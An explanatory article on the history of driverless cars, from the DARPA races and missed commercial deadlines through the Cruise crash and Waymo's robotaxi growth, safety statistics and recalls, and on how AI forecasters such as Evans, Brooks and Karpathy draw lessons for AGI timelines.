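# Self-driving cars as a precedent for AI deployment: the missed deadlines and Waymo's growth

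## What was promised for driverless cars, and why did it take so much longer?

Software drives a driverless car, using cameras, radar and laser range-finders to follow the road and traffic. Google started a project to build one in 2009. Over the next ten years, Google, carmakers and ride-hailing companies promised such cars to the public, mostly for dates around 2020. Nearly all missed the date, and many then gave up. Robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver) have since become a growing business, chiefly for Waymo, the name Google's project took in 2016. People who try to forecast advanced AI cite this history both as evidence that AI arrives much later than its makers expect and as evidence that a technology can disappoint for years and then spread. Both readings depend on what the companies promised and why they could not deliver it in time.

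Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, using the scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road. A Level 4 car does all the driving and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails, but only inside its operating area (or "operational design domain"), the places, roads and weather in which it is approved to drive itself. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere a competent human could. The operating area matters as much as the level. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks reached Level 4 decades ago, because barriers keep everything else off the track. During tests on public roads, a safety driver, an employee who can take over, usually sits in the car. The car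 still counts as Level 4 because the level depends on what its designers intend it to do, so a company can announce a Level 4 car long before it drives well enough to go without a safety driver.

### From the desert races to Google

The modern effort began with three races that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, organised to help develop driverless military vehicles. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) reports that Congress wanted a third of the military's ground vehicles to run unmanned by 2015. The military missed that deadline, one of the earlier ones for driverless vehicles. On 13 March 2004, fifteen vehicles set out on a 142-mile course through the desert from Barstow, California. None finished, and the best covered 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014). In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, with Stanford University's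 entry, Stanley, fastest at 6 hours and 53 minutes. The third race, in November 2007, covered 60 miles of streets with traffic. Six of the eleven finalists completed it, and a Carnegie Mellon University team won with a converted Chevrolet Tahoe named Boss.

Going from 7.5 miles to 132 in nineteen months was very fast progress, but the organisers had kept the problem small. The desert courses had no moving obstacles. DARPA held the 2007 race on a former air base, where the human-driven traffic was thirty Ford sedans with safety cages and professional drivers. A chase vehicle with an emergency stop control followed each robot. Even so, almost half the robots were out by mid-morning. One truck stopped just before driving into a building, and the Cornell and MIT cars bumped into each other while trying to share a lane. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, the economist John Quiggin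 (2021) blamed the desert trials for his own misplaced enthusiasm, since they had solved only the easiest part of the problem.

Google hired from the race teams. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, led the project, and Chris Urmson came from Carnegie Mellon's winning team. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the engineers to have the cars drive ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. The team finished the first by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). When Google made the project public in October 2010, its cars had driven 140,000 miles, always with a backup driver at the wheel, as AP's *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010) reported. Thrun thought at the time that deployment was more than eight years away, according to the summary of press reports in Robohub's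 *Google' self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010), and his forecast held up better than most later ones.

### The promises and their dates

Brin made a bolder prediction in September 2012, when California's governor came to Google's headquarters to sign a law on testing driverless cars. He told the audience that they could "count on one hand the number of years" until people would experience the technology (*Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars*, Mountain View Voice, 2012). That day he also set a looser deadline, predicting that the cars would be commercially available within a decade (Chea, *California governor signs driverless cars bill*, 2012).

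The boldest commercial promises came in 2016. In August, Ford announced a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing fleets (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). Its press release, which Electrek (2016) reprinted, specified a Level 4 vehicle in high volume. A month later, Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years (*Lyft Co-Founder*). He also expected private car ownership to end because autonomous rides would cost less (Krisher, 2016, *Exec*). General Motors set a date earlier than Ford's 2021 target for mass-producing a car without a wheel or pedals. Elon Musk of Tesla made several predictions. In 2013 he expected Tesla to be making self-driving cars by 2016, and in 2019 he thought a Tesla without a steering wheel or pedals was probably two years away (The Dispatch, *Why the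 Self-Driving Car Craze Slowed Down*).

| Promise | Due | Position on that date |
|---|---|---|
| Musk (2013): self-driving Teslas | 2016 | Tesla sold driver assistance that a human had to supervise |
| Brin (2012): people experience the cars | 2017 | Waymo gave trial rides to selected passengers in Arizona, with safety drivers |
| GM (2018): mass production, no wheel or pedals | 2019 | No such car in production |
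| Ford (2016): high-volume Level 4 car for ride-hailing | 2021 | No such car in production |
| Zimmer (2016): most Lyft rides autonomous | 2021 | Human drivers gave nearly all rides; Lyft had sold its self-driving unit |
| Musk (2019): a Tesla with no wheel or pedals | 2021 | No such car in production |
| Brin (2012): commercially available | 2022 | Waymo sold driverless rides in a small operating area; nobody could buy a driverless car |

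Only Brin's looser deadline was arguably met, and only if riding in a driverless car counts as well as having one. Ford announced a commercial fleet of Level 4 cars, close to what Waymo eventually ran, but still had no driverless cars in commercial service in 2021. The other missed deadlines therefore can't all be explained by companies promising Level 5 when Level 4 was the more sensible goal.

### The bust

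In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first known death involving a fully autonomous vehicle. According to The Dispatch, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, a common occurrence. It also found that the safety driver, whose job was to step in when the software failed, had been watching television on her phone.

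That December Waymo opened a paid service, Waymo One, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Only a few hundred people who had taken part in its trial could book a ride, and safety drivers still sat behind the wheel. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020.

By then its competitors were leaving. Uber handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020, and Lyft sold its own to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021. The start-up Argo AI closed in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped financing it. One estimate from late that year put total investment in the field at at least $160 billion. The Dispatch connects the first two exits with the pandemic, which forced ride-hailing companies to cut costs. The pandemic probably explains the timing of those exits, but it cannot explain the delay in driverless cars, because Musk's first deadline and GM's had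 both passed before it began.

### Why good demonstrations proved so little

Driving 100 miles through California without help can make a car seem nearly finished even if it is much less safe than a human driver. Suppose the car makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. It would still have about a 90% chance of completing a 100-mile route without one (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), and a team that can repeat failed attempts would soon get a clean run. Drivers in the United States have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 530,000 miles or so. If each of the car's mistakes led to a crash, it would crash about 500 times as often as they do.

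Tesla's 2016 video of a car apparently driving itself was even weaker evidence than an honest demonstration. According to The Dispatch, the car had crashed, and an engineer later testified that he had helped stage the video. When Waymo released footage of its early routes, it said that demonstration videos are fun to make but that the real difficulty is scaling up to millions of safe rides.

Rare cases, often called "the long tail", separate the two. Each is uncommon, but together they are frequent, and a driverless car must handle them. Road works were a known example in 2012, when Google's software still required the human to take control in construction zones. Companies discovered other cases only when a car encountered them. Two Waymo cars once hit the same towed pickup truck within a few minutes of each other, and the company recalled the software. The second collision illustrates how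 a gap in the software affects every car in a fleet, since they all run the same program, whereas human drivers do not all misjudge the same situation.

Engineers measure reliability in nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines and one that works 99.9% of the time has three, so each further nine removes 90% of the remaining failures. If a car makes one dangerous mistake per 1,000 miles, it makes 1,000 in a million miles. The next nine removes 900 of those, the one after that 90, and the one after that 9. Each nine removes fewer mistakes than the last but takes at least as much work, because the remaining mistakes come from increasingly rare situations. A test fleet has to drive about ten times as far to encounter them as often as it did the previous batch. A team that reached three nines in a few years could easily believe it was almost done when most of the work was still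 ahead.

By 2012, Google's cars had gone about 50,000 miles without what Brin called a safety-critical intervention by the human driver, the Mountain View Voice reported. He judged this "not good enough". It amounts to between four and five nines of reliability per mile. Drivers in the United States travel about 92 million miles per death, which is just short of eight nines. The two numbers measure different things, and because many interventions prevent nothing worse than a scrape, the gap in real safety was smaller than three nines. But Google's figure came from driving in which humans already helped with certain situations, which made the software look better than it was.

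### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

If a company's cars do become as safe as human drivers, the company still has to confirm it, which is remarkably hard to do for deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. For comparison they used the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

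The method is to imagine a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers and ask how long it could stay lucky. Its chance of a death in any one mile is F = 0.0000000109, so its chance of getting through that mile without one is R = 1 − F. The chance of n such miles in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Once n is large enough to push this chance down to 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the fleet is not that dangerous. With C for the confidence level, here 0.95, the condition and its solution are:

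C = 1 − Rⁿ

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about twelve and a half years to drive the required distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, less than half of one percent of that distance.

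This is also the easiest version of the test, because it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, or twenty years. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would cover in 400 years. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the fleet really is 20% safer than human drivers, it would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence. Injuries and crashes are more common, so testing for them takes far less driving. A record with no reported injuries becomes convincing after 3.9 million miles, and one with no reported crashes after 1.6 million, which the hundred cars could drive in a month. A developer could therefore learn fairly early whether its cars had too many minor collisions, while still knowing almost nothing about how often they would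 kill someone.

The calculation treats mileage as the only evidence, but developers also use simulation and staged tests of particular situations, which the two researchers recommended because mileage alone is not enough. Their benchmark covers all American driving, so a Level 4 service in a few suburbs would need a different one. The calculation may also understate the problem. Lorenzo Strigini, a safety researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), thinks its conclusion is correct but notes that it assumes an unchanging system in unchanging use. Developers constantly revise their software and move into new streets, and strictly speaking each change weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

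The launches were late mainly because the cars were not reliable enough. No company waited to complete 275 million miles before launching, so the statistics did not directly cause the delay. They do help explain why the firms that persisted moved so cautiously, first using safety drivers and then operating in small areas. A large fleet could cover the distance quickly. Kalra noted in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that 10,000 cars would take about six weeks. But the best evidence that a large fleet is safe comes from running one, so a company without that evidence has to start small.

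## How did Waymo's service grow after Cruise's ended?

By August 2023, Waymo and Cruise, a start-up that General Motors had bought in 2016, both had permission to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Cruise stopped its driverless service that October, and GM ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024. Waymo grew from about 10,000 paid rides a week in 2023 to more than half a million by November 2026.

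### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. It stopped, then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

A human driver might also have failed to avoid the woman, but would probably not have kept driving. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some kinds of collision. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that studied the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and lost track of her. When Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software, it estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.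 Its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so the company could easily have missed this case in testing.

Cruise also failed to disclose the dragging, which its staff knew about by the next morning, when they began meeting officials. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, staff did not mention the dragging aloud because they intended to play the full video and expected it to show what had happened. Bad internet connections disrupted the video in several meetings, including those with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. Cruise left the dragging out of its early written reports to NHTSA and gave journalists an account that ended before the dragging began. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to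 deceive the officials they met.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report. All three penalties concerned what Cruise had told the authorities, and they totaled about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the business.

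GM withdrew on 10 December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Cruise had returned to testing with safety drivers by then, but had not restarted its driverless service. It had corrected the software within weeks of the crash, but losing trust and permits set it back more than a year while Waymo kept growing. Whether Cruise's cars were generally more dangerous than Waymo's is unknown. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted 50 Cruise crashes and 89 Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024 that were serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. But only Waymo had published its driverless mileage, so the institute could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise.

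### How Waymo opened new cities

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited operation in Austin in 2024. Before Waymo opens in a city, its employees drive the streets to map the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights in detail. The car compares this map with what its sensors detect to work out exactly where it is and to notice changes. Waymo then tests with safety drivers, and usually carries its own employees without a driver before it admits the public.

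The cars use three kinds of sensor because each has different weaknesses. Cameras read signs and signals but struggle in glare and darkness. Laser range-finders measure shapes and distances at night, and radar measures speed and works well in fog and rain. Engineers can test new software without endangering anyone by replaying situations from the fleet's recordings in simulation and varying them, for instance by making a pedestrian step out sooner.

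Remote assistance covers some of the situations that the software still cannot resolve. The car stops or slows and sends a question to a remote employee, who answers it without steering. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 such stops from July to September 2026, which is about four per 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. Measured by miles driven without help, the cars have only two to three nines of reliability (99% to 99.9%). They can still be safe because most of these situations only delay the passenger. The arrangement depends on the software detecting when the car needs help, which Cruise's software did not do after the car ran over the pedestrian.

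Waymo has also tried to make each car cheaper. Its sixth generation of equipment uses 13 cameras instead of 29 and four laser range-finders instead of five. The company installs this equipment in the Ojai, an electric van made by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. The van became available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

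Machine learning had long helped Waymo's cars recognise objects and predict how they would move, and newer AI models took on more of the driving. In 2024 Waymo's researchers presented EMMA, an experimental model built on Google's Gemini that plans a path directly from camera images. It could process only a few images at a time and did not use the cars' lasers or radar. By December 2025 Waymo was describing one large model as the basis for the programs that drive the cars, simulate traffic and grade the driving. Gemini's general knowledge helps this model interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it.

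In February 2026 Waymo added a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator can produce camera and laser data for events the fleet has hardly ever recorded, such as a tornado. These tools are meant to help with rare cases, but Waymo has not published measurements that separate their effect from that of better sensors and more driving. They played no part in starting driverless service, because Waymo had been selling rides in Phoenix for four years before it presented EMMA.

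### How fast has the service grown?

Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold in about two years, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The market-research firm Sacra gives a figure of 450,000 for December 2025. In February 2026 Waymo itself said only that it gave more than 400,000, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The company's latest figure is more than half a million, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

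| Date | Paid rides a week | Where the service ran |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | Phoenix, San Francisco |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | Los Angeles added |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | Austin added |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | Atlanta added |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 | six metropolitan areas |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 | 14 or 15 cities |

Waymo's fleet grew from about 700 cars in August 2024 to about 4,000 in November 2026, when each car averaged roughly 18 rides a day. Counts of the cities it serves differ, probably because they divide the same urban areas differently. Reports from September 2026 gave either 13 metropolitan areas or 14 cities, Hong counted 15 cities at the end of October, and Sacra counted 14 a few days later.

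If rides grow from N₁ to N₂ in t months at a steady percentage rate, they double every

T = t × ln(2) / ln(N₂/N₁)

months. From May 2023 to April 2025, rides grew 25-fold in 23 months, so they doubled about every five months. From February to November 2026, they went from about 400,000 to about 500,000 in nine months, a doubling time of 28 months. Both of the 2026 figures are minimums, so the second result is rough. But even if the November figure were really 600,000, the doubling time would be 15 months, three times as long as in the early period.

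California's records are more exact, because companies must report every ride to the state. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard calculates that this was 50% more than a year earlier, a rate at which rides double about every 20 months. The records leave out growth in other states, where most of the new cities are, but they confirm that growth has slowed in Waymo's biggest market.

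Waymo's growth seems to have slowed in absolute as well as percentage terms. Its weekly rides rose by about 25,000 a month between April and December 2025, and by about 11,000 a month between February and November 2026. Part of the reason was a halt to freeway rides in May, after which California trips fell until September. A shortage of cars is a less likely explanation, because Waymo's California mileage rose 18% from the second quarter to the third while rides fell 3%, and 47.9% of the third-quarter miles had no passenger aboard. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that some of the driving was to prepare for new areas.

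Waymo had aimed for one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. With six weeks left, it reported "more than half a million", so it was little more than halfway to its target unless that figure was a considerable understatement. eWeek had calculated that the service could reach a million by early 2026 if it kept growing as it had over the previous two years. The calculation was correct, since two more doublings at five months each would have taken it to a million in February 2026, but growth slowed.

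### Is it safer than human drivers?

On the streets where it has driven most, Waymo almost certainly causes fewer injuries per mile than human drivers. The best independent evidence is the IIHS study, which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years companies had to report even small scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers often reported nothing. The researchers therefore read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a typical driver would have reported to the police, which left 64 Waymo crashes. Compared with human drivers in the same places, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than humans'.

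A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers covers more miles, 56.7 million, and reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had. The company has since extended the analysis to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The extended analysis uses police records from the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. It found 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second figure is based on about three such crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had.

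Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because it assumes that 32% of such crashes go unreported. This adjustment improves its result only modestly, from a reduction in injury crashes of about 74% to 82%. IIHS's figure of 81% is very close to Waymo's, but IIHS relied on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied.

Insurance claims are a partial check on who was responsible for crashes. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo researchers found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. A second study, covering 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. It also compared Waymo's cars, which are newer than most, with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

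The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported two limits of the IIHS study: it includes no freeway driving, and Waymo's cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the effect, because Waymo finds equally large reductions in airbag deployments and in injuries to pedestrians, neither of which depends on having a passenger. Hawkins noted in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates also object that the data are incomplete.

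Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Waymo had passed 300 million driverless miles by late October 2026. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million would be enough for a fleet with no deaths, but at least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved Waymo's cars, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe. Another vehicle hit the Waymo car in both crashes, but both deaths count because the comparison ignores fault. With two deaths, the same method requires about 580 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have about 3.3 deaths in 300 million miles, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

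### Recalls and inquiries

Injury statistics can miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that autumn, at least five of them after the company had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

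That same month a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted NHTSA that day. NHTSA opened an investigation, but Waymo kept operating. A collision with a pedestrian therefore does not by itself end a driverless service. Comparing the two companies' cases doesn't show how much prompt disclosure mattered, because the injuries in the Cruise crash were far more serious.

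Waymo has had more trouble on freeways, which none of the favourable safety comparisons cover. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, nearly its whole fleet, and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into a closed section of US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Popa reported that the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November until the company shows that its cars can respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Google's engineers had known since at least 2012 that the cars had difficulty with construction zones.

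### Costs and competitors

Waymo still loses money. Its parent company, Alphabet, doesn't publish separate results for it, but the division that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. A year earlier it lost $1.43 billion. Sacra estimated in February that Waymo's own revenue was running at $355 million a year. A person quoted by the financial news service Octus said the company was losing money even before interest, taxes and depreciation. Investors have funded the expansion so far, with Waymo raising $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion and borrowing another $5 billion in October.

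Tesla began selling rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and removed the employee from some cars in January 2026. Its cars use cameras but no laser range-finders, which makes them cheaper to build. In July The Philadelphia Inquirer still described the company as testing driverless vehicles. Tesla does not publish the mileage needed to compare its crash rate with Waymo's.

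Waymo's closest rivals in scale are Chinese. Baidu's Apollo Go reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo was giving each week that April. Pony.ai and WeRide each had around 1,000 robotaxis by early 2026, and both were expanding in the Middle East.

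## What have writers on AI concluded from the delay and the recovery?

Some writers on AI took the missed deadlines as a sign that machines with general human abilities were decades away. Others thought critics had dismissed driverless cars too soon. They disagree partly because they wrote at different times and partly because they define "driverless car" differently. Some include a car that gives paid rides in Phoenix, while others include only a car that can go anywhere with no human help.

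### Benedict Evans, 2018 to 2025

In March 2018 the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued in *Steps to autonomous cars* that when cars will drive themselves depends on where they are driving. Phoenix is easier than San Francisco, he wrote, which is easier than Naples or Moscow. A car might be Level 4 in one neighbourhood and only Level 2 in the next on the same trip. Companies would start in the easy places because even partial autonomy is valuable. A truck that drove itself only on highways would still be worth building, since highways make up 80 to 90% of a long-haul truck's mileage. Evans therefore doubted that a single "first" autonomous car would go on sale in 2023 or 2027, and thought there might be many firsts or none.

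Evans was right about the geography, since Waymo has spread city by city from Phoenix. But the date mattered too. Even the easy suburbs had no driverless service for the general public until October 2020, and Evans conceded that passengers need a yes-or-no answer on whether they can sleep in the back. He predicted gradual spread, which supports neither the pessimists nor the optimists. A reader who accepted his prediction would have expected little from the promises for 2021 and been less discouraged when they were not met.

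By January 2022 Evans was more pessimistic. In *Tech questions for 2022*, he looked back on a "period of euphoria" when driverless cars had seemed imminent. He wrote that full autonomy might be as many decades away as "general AI" (AGI, or AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities), and might even require it. This is the slow-arrival reading, but only for a car that can drive anywhere. Evans still expected many kinds of more limited automation in the meantime, and Waymo had already been selling one of them, driverless rides in Phoenix, for over a year.

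Evans's November 2025 presentation, *AI eats the world*, charts how many robotaxi rides Californians took each month over two years. Companies had by then spent tens of billions of dollars and repeatedly missed their promised dates, and Evans commented that automatic cars "might be starting to work", which cautiously supports the recovery reading. However, he did not offer the cars as a model for other AI. The chart comes near the end, as a reminder that there is new technology besides chatbots, and Evans thinks large language models differ from PCs and smartphones because nobody knows how much better they could get. He discusses hype and bubbles in general terms but does not apply the hype cycle to cars in any of the three texts.

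### Driving as a lower bound on general AI

The simplest way to use driverless cars as evidence of slow arrival is to point at Elon Musk. A columnist for The Dispatch did this for a time, citing his predictions to show that AI hype was overblown. It shows mainly that Musk's dates are unreliable. In May 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, made a more serious argument from two premises. An AI with general human abilities could drive a car, so AGI cannot arrive before driverless cars do. And Chris Urmson, the former leader of Google's project, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years". Therefore:

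date of AGI ≥ date of driverless cars ≥ 2019 + 30 = 2049

Brooks considered driving a very low bound for AGI. In a survey that asked 18 people when AGI would arrive, the average answer was 2099. Brooks answered 2200 and later wished he had said 2300.

One reader challenged the second premise in the comments, quoting a fuller remark in which Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years and then a phase-in over 30 to 50. Brooks answered that Urmson meant Level 5 was that far away. But Urmson was describing how long the cars would take to spread, and they would have the ability to drive themselves as soon as the first ones worked. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public only seventeen months after Brooks wrote. Brooks can fairly reply that a person can drive almost anywhere and a Level 4 car cannot. In that case, though, the 30 to 50 years is his own estimate for Level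 5, and he can't cite Urmson for it.

A bigger problem is that AI can master hard intellectual work before it masters driving. Language models write software and pass bar exams, while nobody has built a Level 5 car. Seeing and moving, which people find easy, are often harder for machines than reasoning, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. An AI that could do any office job but could not drive would fall short of AGI as Brooks defines it, but it would still have many of the effects that make people want to know when AGI will arrive. So the bound may hold for a machine that can do everything a person can, but we cannot use it to predict when AI will transform science or office work.

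The estimate for driving also assumes that engineers get little help from AI. If AI becomes very good at engineering first, driverless cars could arrive sooner, and 2049 would no longer be a safe lower bound for them or for AGI. Evans also suggests that full autonomy might require AGI. If it does, the date of the Level 5 car depends on the date of AGI and can't be independent evidence for it.

### How Brooks's own forecasts have done

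Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) covered the sixth scorecard, which he issued after Cruise had stopped its driverless service. He warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might come very soon. AI instead drove a surge in investment, and Evans puts capital spending by the four biggest technology companies at about $400 billion in 2025.

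His record on driverless cars is better, but mixed. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032, even in a restricted area. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He does not count it, because remote staff help the cars and because they stop in fewer places than human drivers do. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the cars rarely dropped him right at his house.

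Brooks has evidence that the remote help matters. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The software could treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a request to remote staff for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo paused the service. On an ordinary day in November, Brooks stood in front of an empty Waymo three times to keep it from squeezing past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back. He thinks a remote employee eventually turned the car around.

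Even so, Brooks's reason for discounting the service is weak. SAE's scale allows remote advice to a Level 4 car as long as the software does the driving. Brooks repeats a belief that the cars need help every few miles, but California's records for summer 2026 show about one stop for remote assistance every 200 miles. His 2018 prediction did not mention remote staff, so as he worded it, it was too pessimistic.

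Brooks's forecast of how fast the service would spread looks much better. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five at the end of 2025 and had promised five more for 2026. It beat that promise. *Robotaxis actually rule*, from Sherwood News, counted 11 markets during the year, and by November the count was 14 or 15. Reaching 50 by the end of 2027 would still require more than tripling that number in a year. Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives and others had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

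### Karpathy and the march of nines

Around 2014 Andrej Karpathy took a flawless ride through Palo Alto in one of Google's cars and concluded that the technology was very close. He led Tesla's AI work from 2017 to 2022 and wrote in 2024 that self-driving was a case study for AGI. In June 2025 Electrek's *Tesla’s former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* reported his caution about the cars themselves. That October he explained his view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

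He attributes the long wait that followed to a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. He thinks the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla. That is one nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years, so the four nines between 90% and 99.999% would take seven to ten years at the same pace. This estimate is rough because a larger team or better tools could shorten the time per nine, and he was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained.

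The argument applies to other AI only where mistakes are serious. Karpathy accepts this limit and exempts casual programming, but he applies the argument to software that companies rely on, where one security flaw can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel raised the common reply that human drivers go about seven years between mistakes, a far stricter standard than anyone would set for a coding agent (an AI that writes and runs programs on its own). But an agent that produces code all day does seven years of human work in much less time, so a catastrophe that is rare for the amount of work done would still happen fairly often.

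Patel had two better objections. The first was that developers of driverless cars spent much of the decade teaching them to see and make sense of unfamiliar scenes, while newer AI models start with some of that ability. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, because the models still make many mistakes. The second was that a company has to build another car for each additional robotaxi, whereas another copy of a model costs little. Karpathy agreed that software is vastly easier to change and spread than anything physical, and said he would expect much faster adoption. His concession considerably weakens the case for using driverless cars to predict how quickly other AI will spread.

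Karpathy also said that self-driving was "not even near done". He argued that Waymo had few cars, that they were not yet economical, and that remote staff were still involved, though he admitted that he did not know the details of Waymo's system. He would consider self-driving done when driverless cars are so common that people no longer need a driving licence. Nobody will meet that standard for many years, but if the standard is a paid ride with no driver in the car, Waymo met it in 2020.

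Karpathy's forecast for AI agents depends on a similar choice of definition. He expected agents that could replace an employee or an intern to take about a decade. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who defines agents differently, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he heard the interview. Karpathy described his decade as an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. Brooks drew on the same cars and preferred the year 2300. The history of driverless cars may be a good reason to distrust an early date, but it seems to give little help in choosing a later one.

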